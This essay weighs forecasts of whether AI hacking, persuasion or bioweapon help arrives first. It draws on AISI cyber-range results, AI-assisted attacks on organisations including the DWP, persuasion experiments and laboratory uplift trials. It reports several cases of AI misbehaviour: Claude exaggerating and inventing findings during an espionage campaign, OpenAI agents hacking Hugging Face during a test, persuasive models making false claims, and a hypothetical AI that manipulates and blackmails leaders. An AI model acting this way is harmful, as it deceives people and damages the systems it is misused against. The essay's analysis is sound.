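| *AI 2027* | Coding, hacking, help with biological weapons | Turmoil for junior programmers, automated AI research | AI that outperforms people at every cognitive task | Companies train AI for coding and AI research first |
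| Forethought: silent intelligence explosion | Automated AI research | Superintelligence | Most other changes | AI improves faster than its other uses can spread |
| Forethought: turbocharged economy (also roughly Erdil and Barnett) | Automation of ordinary work | Faster research in many fields | Intelligence explosion | AI is useful for most work before it can replace researchers |
| Forethought: epistemics first | AI in information and decision-making | More independent AI in the same systems | Superintelligence | Platforms that people already use can adopt AI quickly |
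| Survey of 2016 | Translation, essays | Driving, retail | Surgery, mathematics, AI research | None; the order comes from separate forecasts |

Some of these orders conflict less than they seem to. *AI 2027* mostly gives the date at which one company has an ability, whereas Forethought focuses on when society changes. Millions of people could well rely on AI for news and advice before any company has automated its research, and the first company to do so could well have systems in its laboratory that are far ahead of anything the public has seen.

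The sequences may place persuasion differently for a similar reason. MacAskill and Moorhouse worry about AI that disrupts public reasoning, which might require only large amounts of cheap, passable text. The officials in *AI 2027* worry about AI that is better at propaganda than professionals, which is much harder to achieve.

The proposed sequences differ on whether AI research takes off before or after the wider economy changes. The answer depends on how quickly the software loop accelerates and how quickly companies adopt AI, so more careful definitions won't settle it. The sequences differ less on physical work. Only the survey put driving and retail ahead of research, and that part of its order looks least accurate in 2026.

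### Would everything arrive at once?

If an intelligence explosion is fast enough, all of these orders might be irrelevant. Superintelligence would arrive first, and the other challenges would follow too quickly for anyone to deal with one before the next arrived.

The estimates that Chan and colleagues use make this a serious possibility. With the average values for the three subfields of AI, each doubling of software quality takes about 76% as long as the one before. The first takes 4.5 months, the second about 3.4 and the third about 2.6. After nine doublings, which take roughly 17 months, software is improving more than ten times as fast, so progress that used to take a year takes about five weeks.

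If one continues this sum, all later doublings together take less than two more months, however many there are. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that such models break down at the extreme, because researchers have to solve some problems one after another and hardware speed is limited. The acceleration may also never start, since the 90% interval for r extends below 1 in two of the three subfields.

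If the pace does rise tenfold, two digital challenges that would otherwise have come two years apart would come about ten weeks apart. Few parliaments could pass a well-considered law on the first before the second arrived.

This bunching would mostly affect challenges late in the explosion, because the pace starts out close to normal. On the same figures, a two-year gap beginning at the start of the explosion would shrink only to about 14 months. A government would have less time than it expected, but still enough to learn something from the first challenge.

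A gap caused by construction hardly shrinks. If a weapon requires a new kind of factory that takes two years to build, AI can shorten the design work, but the factory still opens about two years after the design is ready. Even a plant built in ten months, like Tesla's in Shanghai, takes about four times as long as the ten weeks between the two digital challenges. A fast explosion would therefore bring digital challenges closer together, but many physical ones would still come much later.

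Challenges that require industry on a huge scale need many factories. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine automated factories that can each build a copy of themselves in two years. If three-quarters of them are building copies at any time, the number of factories doubles about every two and a half years. They also calculate that a $100,000 robot that replaces manual workers could pay for itself in less than six months, so the number of robots might double twice a year if owners reinvested the earnings.

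A thousandfold expansion takes about ten doublings, or 25 years at the factories' rate and five years at the robots' rate. At either rate, mass robotics would arrive long after the digital challenges. But fruit flies can double their biomass in less than a week, and MacAskill and Moorhouse take this as a hint of how fast industry might eventually grow. At one doubling a week, the expansion would take ten weeks, and the physical challenges would catch up with the digital ones. They don't claim that industry will grow that fast, and nobody has built a machine that reproduces itself as an insect does.

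Another reply is that many challenges could arrive before the explosion. If AI masters narrow domains such as cyber operations long before it outperforms people in general, as Chan and colleagues think it may, society will have more time to respond. They don't estimate the gap, but it could well be years. Even in *AI 2027*, one of the fastest scenarios, two years pass between the first AI that is good at hacking and superintelligence.

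Forethought makes a related argument against planning only for superintelligence. Technology rarely improves in one large jump, so weaker systems should be able to change a lot before the strongest ones exist. About a billion people were using chatbots every week three years after ChatGPT launched, which suggests that useful AI doesn't always take decades to spread. If AI progress keeps accelerating, Genewein and colleagues expect something more like a series of transformations than a single large step, as breakthroughs arrive in different fields.

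The objection limits how precise a useful order can be. Forecasters who can't date superintelligence to within several years have little chance of correctly ranking two digital challenges that will arrive ten weeks apart. They can more realistically predict which challenges will arrive before the explosion, which will arrive in quick succession during it, and which can't arrive until the necessary factories exist.

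## Did cyber attacks come first, as predicted?

Of the challenges forecasters expect early, hacking has the most evidence so far. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, predicted in 2025 that AI would scare people with hacking before it scared them with bioterrorism. His post *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, gave three reasons: AI was improving especially fast at coding, hacking doesn't require laboratory supplies, and there are more hackers than would-be terrorists.

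As of December 2026, he looks mostly right. AI can carry out long attacks on simulated networks by itself, and several governments say that attackers have used it against them. But his prediction is about fear, so a frightening test result is enough to make it come true. Nobody has yet measured how much damage AI has added to what hackers would have done anyway.

### Attacks on simulated companies

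The most detailed evidence comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which has tested the hacking abilities of AI models since 2023. Some of its tests are short tasks that each require one skill. Others are cyber ranges, simulated networks in which a model has to plan and carry out a whole attack.

One range, The Last Ones, imitates a company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely, and AISI estimates that it would take people about 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that an Anthropic model was the first to finish the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. The model failed on a second range, Cooling Tower, which involves the kind of computers that control industrial machinery.

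In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gave results for a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished The Last Ones twice as often and also completed Cooling Tower. Each version had only ten attempts, so some of the improvement on The Last Ones could be luck. In December, two OpenAI models solved a much harder range called Zero Energy.

| Range | Results published | Model | Complete attacks |
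|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | April 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | None (16 of 32 steps on average) |
| The Last Ones | April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 (22 steps on average) |
| The Last Ones | May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | December 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
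| Zero Energy | December 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs |
| Zero Energy | December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

AISI uses the short tasks to estimate how fast AI is improving. It measures a task's length by how long a human expert needs to complete it, then estimates the longest tasks a model can complete with an 80% success rate. In November 2025, it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, or growing almost threefold a year. In February 2026, it lowered its estimate of the doubling time to 4.7 months, or almost sixfold growth a year.

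Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then far exceeded both trends. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, could reliably do tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. At one doubling every 4.7 months, that task length would have grown to about 45 minutes by April 2026. Instead, Mythos Preview succeeded every time on all six tasks that take experts eight hours or more.

AISI doesn't know whether this is a new trend or a single jump. Six long tasks are too few for a precise estimate, and for some of them experts guessed how long a human would take. Epoch AI also found a jump when it combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks. It put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, and GPT-5.5 two to three months ahead. So the jump is probably real, though its size depends on the test.

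These results support the first two of Alexander's reasons. AISI's estimate of 4.7 months is close to the 4.2 months that METR's data imply for software tasks in general, which is expected if AI's hacking ability improves along with its coding ability. The attacks also require only computers, and a run on The Last Ones with Claude Opus 4.6 cost about $85.

OpenAI's classifications also changed quickly. In February 2026, it treated GPT-5.3-Codex as its first model with "High" cyber capability, as a precaution. On 1 September, it classified GPT-6 Astra as its first "Critical" model. OpenAI's 2025 rules reserved that level for models that could, for example, devise and carry out new kinds of attacks on well-protected targets given only a broad goal.

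OpenAI went from one threshold to the next in about seven months, but it sets these thresholds and decides when a model has crossed them. The thresholds also don't clearly support the prediction that cyber attacks would come first, since both OpenAI and Anthropic had introduced stronger safeguards against biological misuse in 2025.

### A range built to last

Zero Energy provides an outside check on OpenAI's judgement. It simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research, with much stronger security than The Last Ones. AISI didn't plant a route for the attacker to find. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI spent five months building the range and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it.

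On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced that both models had solved the range in every completed run. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429 for GPT-6 Astra, compared with 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took a little over five hours and cost about $50.

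The models had to do some original research. They formed hypotheses about how the network worked, designed experiments to test them and built their own tools. AISI hadn't seen this on its earlier ranges. This behaviour also makes the result more worrying than a higher score on The Last Ones would be, because a company can't protect itself just by fixing well-known weaknesses.

### What the simulations leave out

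Neither The Last Ones nor Zero Energy had a security team, human or AI. Zero Energy had automatic protection on its machines, but nobody to respond to what it detected. The Last Ones had no defensive software, and the models faced no penalty there for setting off alarms. In a real company, an employee who noticed something odd could disconnect a few machines and perhaps end the attack. The median run took 15 hours, so a team watching the network day and night would have plenty of time to notice.

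Several other conditions made Zero Energy easier than AISI intended. A setup mistake gave the models more initial access to internal systems than they should have had. AISI had turned off one protective feature for technical reasons, and the software lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. The network was also small and had no cloud services, which most organisations now use, so its security differed from theirs.

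Some test conditions probably made the models look weaker than they are. In The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), AISI calls its findings "a floor, not a ceiling". AISI says larger budgets, better supporting software or a human guide could each improve the results.

Peter Haigh, deputy chief technology officer of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which advises British organisations on security, takes a middle view. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, he cautions that the test doesn't prove AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation or evade a capable security team. But he adds that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

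The tests are therefore much better evidence about a typical company with nobody watching its network than about a bank with a large security team. What these models could do to well-defended targets is uncertain mostly because the tests had no defenders, and AISI could reduce that uncertainty by adding some. For the next version of Zero Energy, AISI plans to isolate the network better and to test attacks that start outside the network separately from those that start inside.

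### From restricted models to open ones

AISI tested the Astra models with their cyber safeguards switched off, which ordinary customers can't do. OpenAI has given only a small group of testers access to GPT-6 Astra's full cyber abilities. So by late 2026, AI that can attack a well-protected network had reached the laboratory but was not yet available to many people.

This is likely to change once open-weight models catch up. Their developers publish the parameters, so anyone with the hardware can run the models and alter them, including by removing safeguards. The developers can't monitor these users or take the models back.

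AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that open-weight models trail closed ones by four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. The best open-weight model for hacking that AISI had tested was GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. It performed about as well on short tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model released four months earlier, and about as well on the ranges as Claude Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier.

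The comparison on the ranges is the weaker evidence, because AISI has only a few of them. A model may also get stuck on a range because it loses track of a long plan, even if it knows enough about hacking. CAISI, the American government's centre for testing AI models, rates GLM-5.2 close to GPT-5.2 in overall ability. GPT-5.2 came out in December 2025, so the overall gap is about six months, and open models don't seem to be unusually far behind in hacking.

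If the lag stays the same, open-weight models would match the September version of Astra between January and April 2027. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves Britain's toughest cyber test* says that AISI also considers 2027 possible. But the lag might change. AISI measured it against models from before the April 2026 jump, and warns that its estimate doesn't show whether open models will make the same jump.

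Alexander assumed that open models would trail by a year or two, and expected them to slow further once AI became good at hacking, because governments would press developers to hold back open releases. So far, the gap in cyber has narrowed instead. Z.ai did delay publishing the parameters of its next model, GLM-5.3, because of how well it could find and exploit security flaws, as Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported in August, but the planned delay was only two weeks.

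Open models can also be much cheaper. AISI estimates that a long run on a cyber range costs about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model. The cheaper model is less capable, but someone who attacks thousands of organisations at once may care more about the price of each attempt than its chance of success.

### Attacks on real organisations

Attackers don't have to wait for open models if they can misuse closed ones. In *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), Anthropic said a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations and had broken into a few. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80 to 90% of the work and that people stepped in only for a few important decisions.

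Claude also exaggerated some of its findings and occasionally made things up, so the attackers had to check its work. The report came out in November 2025, five months before a model first finished The Last Ones. AI with human help was therefore already useful to real attackers before it could complete AISI's 32 steps alone.

A year later, such attacks were more common. According to IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears*, the NCSC has seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026, and organisations in several sectors have reported them. Some attacks interrupted services or gave attackers a foothold in a system.

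The best-known case is the attack on Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits to millions of people. The department detected the attack on 26 November and took several online services down as a precaution. Two days after the shutdown, *UK's biggest-spending government department confirms it was hit by cyberattack* (Korea Times, 2026) reported that payments were continuing as normal and the department had found no evidence that personal details had been stolen.

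The online service for universal credit, one of the main benefits, came back after six days. On 2 December, AIAIAI.FYI's *DWP restores universal credit online platform six days after AI-enabled cyber-attack* (2026) listed pensions and a disability benefit among the services still offline.

Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee that the attack on the UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) was "AI-enabled", but didn't explain how. His office said only that the attack's speed and nature suggested AI tools. ThreatRoundup's *UK Prime Minister Says the DWP Hack Was AI-Enabled* (2026) notes that it isn't publicly known who was responsible, which agency judged that AI was involved, or whether AI ran the attack or helped human hackers. Canada's government made a similar claim about an attack on its export permit system, and an AI-assisted attack also recently targeted the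 European Commission.

These cases are good evidence that governments are worried, as Alexander predicted, but weaker evidence of how much AI contributes to the attacks. Officials may have seen signs of AI that they can't publish, but a government that has just lost control of its website also has a reason to describe the attacker as unusually capable.

The available statistics don't settle whether cyber attacks came first. ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'* gives the NCSC's figures for the year to August 2026: 1,831 reports of cyber attacks, of which 337 required the agency's support and 80 were nationally significant. These figures cover attacks of every kind and end just before the reported rise. Even a count of attacks that used AI wouldn't settle the question, since many of the hackers would have attacked without it.

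The figures fit Alexander's third reason, though they count attacks rather than attackers. Many hackers were already active, so AI could increase attacks without anyone new taking up hacking. The NCSC found that the recent AI-assisted attacks exploited old weaknesses and did nothing that an ordinary attacker couldn't do, but were faster, cheaper and more persistent.

There is therefore no public record of a real attacker doing what the Astra models did in Zero Energy. (OpenAI's own agents did hack a real company, Hugging Face, in July 2026, but during a test that went wrong.) The lack of such attacks is roughly what one would expect if only a few people can use the strongest models without safeguards. It also means the worst damage, if it comes, is still ahead. The NCSC thinks it highly likely that by 2028, criminals or states will attack Britain's critical infrastructure with AI-powered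 ransomware, which locks a victim's data until the victim pays.

### Does defence keep pace?

AI can also help defenders. Chan and colleagues suggest that in mostly digital fields such as cybersecurity, threats and protection could both move at the speed of AI. A model that can find a flaw for an attacker can also find it for the company that wrote the software, and can often write the fix. AISI says defenders have already reported significant advances in using recent models to find flaws.

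Defenders also have some advantages. A software company can search its code for flaws before selling it, and once it repairs one, attackers cannot use that flaw against customers who install the repair. The company may also get access to the strongest models months before most attackers do, which is why AISI describes the lag of open models as preparation time.

A software repair doesn't protect anyone until people install it. Chan and colleagues acknowledge in a note that human organisational processes could slow defenders down even in cyber. A hospital may have to test an update on dozens of machines, find a time when doctors can do without them, and get approval from the supplier.

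Suppose an attacker needs 20 days to find a flaw and work out how to exploit it. A defender who starts at the same time needs 10 days to find and repair the flaw, plus 30 days to test and install the repair, so the system is exposed for 20 days. If AI makes both sides' thinking ten times as fast but leaves testing and installation unchanged, the attacker needs 2 days and the defender 31, so the system is exposed for 29 days.

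The result changes if the defender starts first. With a four-month head start, the shortest lag AISI found for open models, the same defender would finish about three months before the attacker began. Early access to good models could therefore outweigh the delay for organisations that can install a repair within a month, provided attackers do have to wait.

Old systems often can't be repaired. Their makers may have gone out of business or stopped issuing updates, and some systems can't run modern security software. ITPro notes that the energy industry still relies on many old systems that weren't designed to connect to the internet. In The Straits Times' *Britain must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years*, Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, blames decades of "doing tech on the cheap". A longer head start helps the owner of such a system only if they use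 it to replace or disconnect the system.

The NCSC's advice after the Zero Energy result reflects both problems. The agency wants organisations to deal with flaws within hours instead of days, and to take offline any old systems they can't properly scan, update or monitor. Haigh admits that none of this is new. If organisations have ignored the same advice for years, better tools may mostly find more flaws that they don't fix.

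The balance between attack and defence will therefore probably vary between organisations. A large cloud company can update its servers quickly and may well become safer as AI improves. A small water company with 20-year-old control equipment is likely to become less safe, at least until it replaces the equipment. Replacement requires money, engineers and planned shutdowns, and AI speeds it up much less than it speeds up the search for flaws.

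## Has superhuman persuasion already arrived?

Persuasion by text, like hacking, needs no laboratory or factory, so we would expect AI to become good at it early. In an October 2023 post that appears in the University of Birmingham's *Super-persuasive AI*, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, predicted superhuman persuasion "well before" superhuman general intelligence and said this might lead to some very strange outcomes.

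Whether he was right depends on what superhuman persuasion means. It could mean that AI changes more minds than expert humans do in a single conversation, that it lets a government or company shift the opinions of a whole population, or that it can steer the few people who make the biggest decisions, such as presidents and chief executives. As of the end of 2026, there is strong evidence that AI can persuade people better than experts do in single conversations, but very little evidence about whole populations, and nobody seems to have tested AI on powerful decision-makers.

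Scott Alexander argues on Astral Codex Ten that AI could become far more persuasive than the best humans. He compares charisma to running speed. If the laws of nature kept anyone from running faster than 15 miles per hour, many athletes would reach that speed. Instead, Usain Bolt is almost alone at the top, which suggests that his record reflects the size of the human population rather than a natural limit. Bill Clinton's charisma is similarly rare, so it would be an odd coincidence if he had reached the natural limit.

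This is a good reason to doubt that Clinton is the limit, but it doesn't show how far above him the limit is. Unlike running speed, persuasion depends on the listener as well as the speaker, and some listeners may not change their minds no matter who is talking. Alexander says that he and his co-authors only "weakly" predict superpersuasion.

### AI against debating champions

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes a 2024 study by Costello, Pennycook and Rand in which brief conversations with GPT-4 reduced people's confidence in various conspiracy theories by about 20%. The effect lasted for a couple of months. Follow-up work suggested that GPT-4 succeeded mainly by citing relevant facts. The experiment showed that AI could weaken firmly held beliefs, but not that it could do so better than a skilled person.

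*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested AI directly against skilled people. Across four experiments, the researchers collected almost 19,000 conversations with 6,923 online participants. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes, and then rated it again. The researchers didn't tell them whether they were talking to a person or to AI. They then compared the change in ratings with that of a control group that had chatted with AI about something unrelated to politics.

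| Human persuaders | Preparation | Change in agreement (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary people | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 19 professional canvassers | Saw the issues a week ahead | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 87 of the best performers from a tournament of 1,154 people | 3 hours of practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8 hours of paid research, 1.5 hours of practice | 8.3 | 4.6 |
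| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 16 hours of paid research and 7 hours of practice in total | 9.7 | 4.1 |

(The last row gives AI's lead within a single experiment, and the others use an average over three.)

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the issues themselves, and the most persuasive could win £1,000. For the coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and read what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. They then made about 50% more factual claims, but their results improved too little to distinguish from chance. Even the best individual changed opinions by about 9.9 points, compared with 13.9 for AI in the same experiments.

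The fourth experiment measured what people did with money. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after talking to either AI or a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. The canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence and AI by 21.3 pence. The difference is large, but giving away part of an unexpected pound is much easier than, say, changing one's vote.

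### Speed more than charm

AI seems to have won mostly because it writes so fast. Its average message had 294 words and arrived almost at once, whereas the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited AI to human message length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. Under those limits, it made about 12 factual claims per conversation, down from 37.

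This isn't quite the superpersuasion Alexander had in mind. The human persuaders within each group differed from one another by less than a point on average, so they seemed to be near a natural limit, probably how much a person can write in 14 minutes. AI got past that limit by writing more, and we don't know whether it is also more charming. Its lead might be smaller in speech, because it couldn't talk many times faster than a person and still be understood. Canvassers might also do better if they could paste in prepared answers, which the experiment didn't allow.

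An earlier and larger set of experiments also suggests that facts matter. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 models discuss 707 political issues with 76,977 people in Britain. Telling a model to provide facts and evidence made it 27% more persuasive than just telling it to be as persuasive as it could. Training models to persuade made them up to 51% more persuasive. Tailoring arguments to the individual, which many people fear most, added less than one point.

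The methods that made AI more persuasive also tended to make it less accurate. When one version of GPT-4o was instructed to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. In the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions, almost 30% of claims were inaccurate.

The false claims were probably a side effect, because telling a model to make things up didn't make it more persuasive. But participants in the 2026 experiments who heard more false claims were hardly more likely to think that the other side had lied, so a campaign that cares only about winning has little reason to make sure its claims are accurate.

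How much more persuasive AI could become is unclear. In 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that training a model with ten times as much computing power would add only about 1.6 points to its persuasive effect. Two versions of GPT-4o, probably the same size, differed by 3.5 points, so new training methods may matter more than size. Research described by Bocconi University suggests that a single AI-written message may already be nearly as persuasive as it can be.

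If so, further gains would have to come from conversations, which were 41 to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message in the 2025 experiments. But *How generative artificial intelligence is upending theories of political persuasion* (Petrova, 2026) describes research in which conversations and customised messages worked no better than one basic argument. The benefit of conversation may depend on the setting.

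### From one conversation to a whole electorate

The effects also fade. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again, five to ten months after most of the conversations. AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. The researchers also detected no remaining effect on donations. In the 2025 experiments, about 40% of the effect remained after one month.

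Participants in both sets of experiments were also paid, about £12 an hour in the later one. In 2025, they could leave after two exchanges and keep their fee, but on average they stayed for seven. So people may be happy to talk politics with AI once they have started, but the researchers had to pay them to start. In Transformer's *AI is persuasive, but that's not the real problem for democracy*, Felix Simon gives this as one reason to doubt that AI will influence elections much. Outside an experiment, a persuasive message has to compete with everything else people could be reading.

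Suppose a campaign gets 5% of voters to have one such conversation and nobody else hears about it. Average agreement across the electorate would rise by about 0.6 points, but only about 0.1 points of that would remain after most of the effect had faded. The initial rise might decide a very close referendum held the next day, but it wouldn't transform public opinion.

In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, the cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier raises a more fundamental objection, that people are too hard to influence. If listening to others had usually harmed our ancestors, humans would have evolved to stop listening. Instead, we evolved to check whom and what to trust. When strangers bombard us with messages and we can't argue back, we mostly ignore whatever contradicts our views, so attempts at mass persuasion usually fail.

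But Mercier also thinks that people readily change their minds when someone gives them a good argument in conversation. AI can hold separate conversations with a million people at once and answer each person's objections, so it could remove one of the main obstacles to mass persuasion that he describes. His view is reassuring only if people can tell good arguments from bad ones, and the participants in 2026 weren't good at noticing false claims.

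Rival campaigns might also cancel each other out. A voter who talks to both parties' AIs may end up with roughly the views she started with. This depends on both sides having AI of similar quality. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that even if everyone has equal access to the models, AI companies could tilt a contest by deciding which positions their models will argue for.

So far, the savings from using AI look modest. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) estimates that AI can persuade a voter for $48 to $74, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional methods. According to the paper, traditional campaigns are much easier to scale up, but the risk is likely to grow as more people use chatbots.

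That growth is the best argument against the sceptics' view. Campaigns struggle to get voters' attention, but a chatbot already has the attention of everyone who asks it for advice. The Decoder's *OpenAI's Sam Altman warned of AI's "superhuman persuasion" in 2023* (2025) cites a survey in which 22% of Americans aged 18 to 21 had asked AI for advice when they felt sad, angry or nervous. In another survey, 52% of American teenagers regularly used AI companions (chatbots that act as friends or partners).

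If half of all voters had a persuasive conversation with the same chatbot shortly before an election, and each changed as much as the paid participants did, average agreement would move by more than six points. Repeated conversations might keep the effect from fading, though no one has tested this properly. But a company that tried to sway an election this way would run a large risk of discovery, since millions of people would have the evidence on their phones.

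The Decoder argues that events in 2025 proved Altman right. It points to vulnerable people who became deeply attached to chatbots, including two teenage boys who took their own lives and whose parents sued AI companies. These cases are good evidence that a long relationship with a chatbot can do serious harm, but they don't show that AI can sway most people, or that it manipulates vulnerable people better than a malicious human would.

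To test whether AI can shift a population's opinions, researchers could offer randomly chosen voters political conversations with AI, without paying them, and measure their opinions months later. The effect might be much smaller than in the experiments so far, because most people could decline.

### Influence over the powerful

A few people matter much more than the average voter, and an operator could spend far more effort on each of them. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe a possibility they call "super-strategy", in which AI would predict how key people will behave, play opponents off against each other, exploit loopholes in rules and look for blackmail material. This requires much more than persuasive writing, and they argue for it without experimental evidence.

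The existing experiments provide little evidence about whether an AI could sway a finance minister. She has advisers and rivals who will point out bad arguments, and she has much more to lose than a participant who gives away part of a £1 bonus. But the experiments involved strangers who talked for 15 minutes, while a minister might use the same AI assistant every day for three years and come to trust it as much as a close colleague. If the assistant mostly gave excellent advice, she might not notice the occasional recommendation that served someone else.

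### Too stubborn to take good advice

MacAskill and Moorhouse also worry that if people learn AI can argue convincingly for anything, they may stop listening to AI arguments altogether. That would protect them from manipulation, but they would also miss a lot of good advice when events might be moving too fast to manage without it. For example, a health ministry might dismiss an accurate warning about a new virus because the AI's case sounded suspiciously persuasive.

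MacAskill and Moorhouse expect an intelligence explosion to produce radical new ideas, perhaps as unsettling as the theory of evolution once was, and they fear that institutions will ignore the most important ones. Mercier's work gives some support to this worry, since he thinks people reject true information more often than they accept false information. People who refuse vaccines, for instance, have usually heard accurate information about them and not believed it.

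There isn't much sign of such stubbornness yet. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business' *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?*, Tormala and Lu found that people were more open to an opposing view when told that it came from AI. Participants considered AI better informed, less biased and less intent on persuading them than a person. Hackenburg and colleagues cite evidence that labelling a message as AI-generated doesn't make it less persuasive. But these attitudes could change quickly after a scandal, for example if a popular chatbot turned out to have secretly promoted a candidate.

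MacAskill and Moorhouse still expect AI to improve public reasoning overall, partly because users will prefer honest models. I expect this to work best where users can later check the advice, as with a weather forecast. It may work much less well in politics, where someone who has been misled might never find out.

### Available, but with unknown effects

In the narrow sense of winning conversations, superhuman persuasion is already available to many people. The 2026 experiments used commercial models, including versions of Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok, with instructions on how to argue. Companies would also find it hard to withdraw the ability. In 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues made a small open-weight model about as persuasive as a much larger model, a version of GPT-4o, by using a program to pick the most persuasive of several possible replies.

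The 2026 paper cites reports that political campaigns and covert influence operations use AI to hold text conversations with the public, but it is unclear how many people they reach or how many minds they change. Lawmakers have begun to regulate AI companions, though mostly because of the danger to users' mental health. New York, for example, requires companion apps to remind people regularly that they are talking to AI.

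By this narrow standard, persuasion came at least as early as hacking. Most conversations with the debaters took place around the end of 2025, a few months before a model first completed AISI's simulated attack on a company network. Also, anyone can use models that out-argue a debating champion, while only a few organisations have full access to the best hacking models. Altman's forecast also looks right so far, since AI doesn't yet outperform people at everything, but we can't judge the "well before" until it does.

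## Do biological weapons come after cyber attacks?

Hacking and persuasion need only computers, but a biological weapon also needs a laboratory and somebody who can work in it. AI can already help design viruses that infect bacteria. According to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*, Stanford University and the Arc Institute said in August 2026 that AI had helped compose complete genomes, and that 16 of the designs became viruses that killed E. coli. But researchers still have to test such designs in a laboratory to find out which work.

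We expect AI to help people plan a biological weapon about as early as it helps them hack, but to help them make one only later.

### Help on paper and help in the laboratory

Researchers call this kind of help "uplift", meaning how much better people do at a task with AI than with ordinary tools such as internet search. Uplift is already large on biology problems that can be solved on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave such problems to 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments. Some of the problems took up to 13 hours. People with AI were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.6 to 6.9). They also beat experts on three of the four sets of problems for which expert scores were available.

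The comparison with experts is less impressive than it sounds, because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and only ten people answered all the written and multiple-choice questions. But AI working alone often did better than novices using it, so a more skilful user could probably have got better results.

The best evidence from a real laboratory points the other way. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and gave them 39 four-hour sessions over the summer of 2025. They worked alone on five tasks that together model the production of a virus, using a harmless virus. A randomly chosen half could use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, while the rest could use only the internet.

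The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). AI seemed to help most with growing cells, where 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the other group, but this difference could be due to chance. The AI group also got further through almost every stage of the work, including tasks they never finished.

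The participants' reports suggest why AI didn't help more. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource, ahead of any single AI model, probably because it is easier to learn a manual skill by watching someone than by reading instructions. AI also made frequent mistakes in the task that depended most on exact details, and beginners may not have known enough to notice them. People who used AI more did no better at growing cells than people who used it less. Over the eight weeks, the AI group became less convinced that AI was helping, while the group without AI became more convinced that it would have helped.

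This trial doesn't rule out uplift from AI. So few people finished that it had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect even if AI had doubled the odds of success. Combining the results from all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI makes success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI could therefore have hindered participants slightly or helped them quite a lot, but a fivefold improvement looks very unlikely.

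That upper limit can be compared with a forecast in the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The forecasters thought the chance of a human-caused outbreak would about double if a future trial found a fivefold uplift. For this trial, they predicted that 27% of the AI group and 12% of the other group would complete the core tasks, far more than did. They overestimated how much AI would help and underestimated how hard the work is for beginners.

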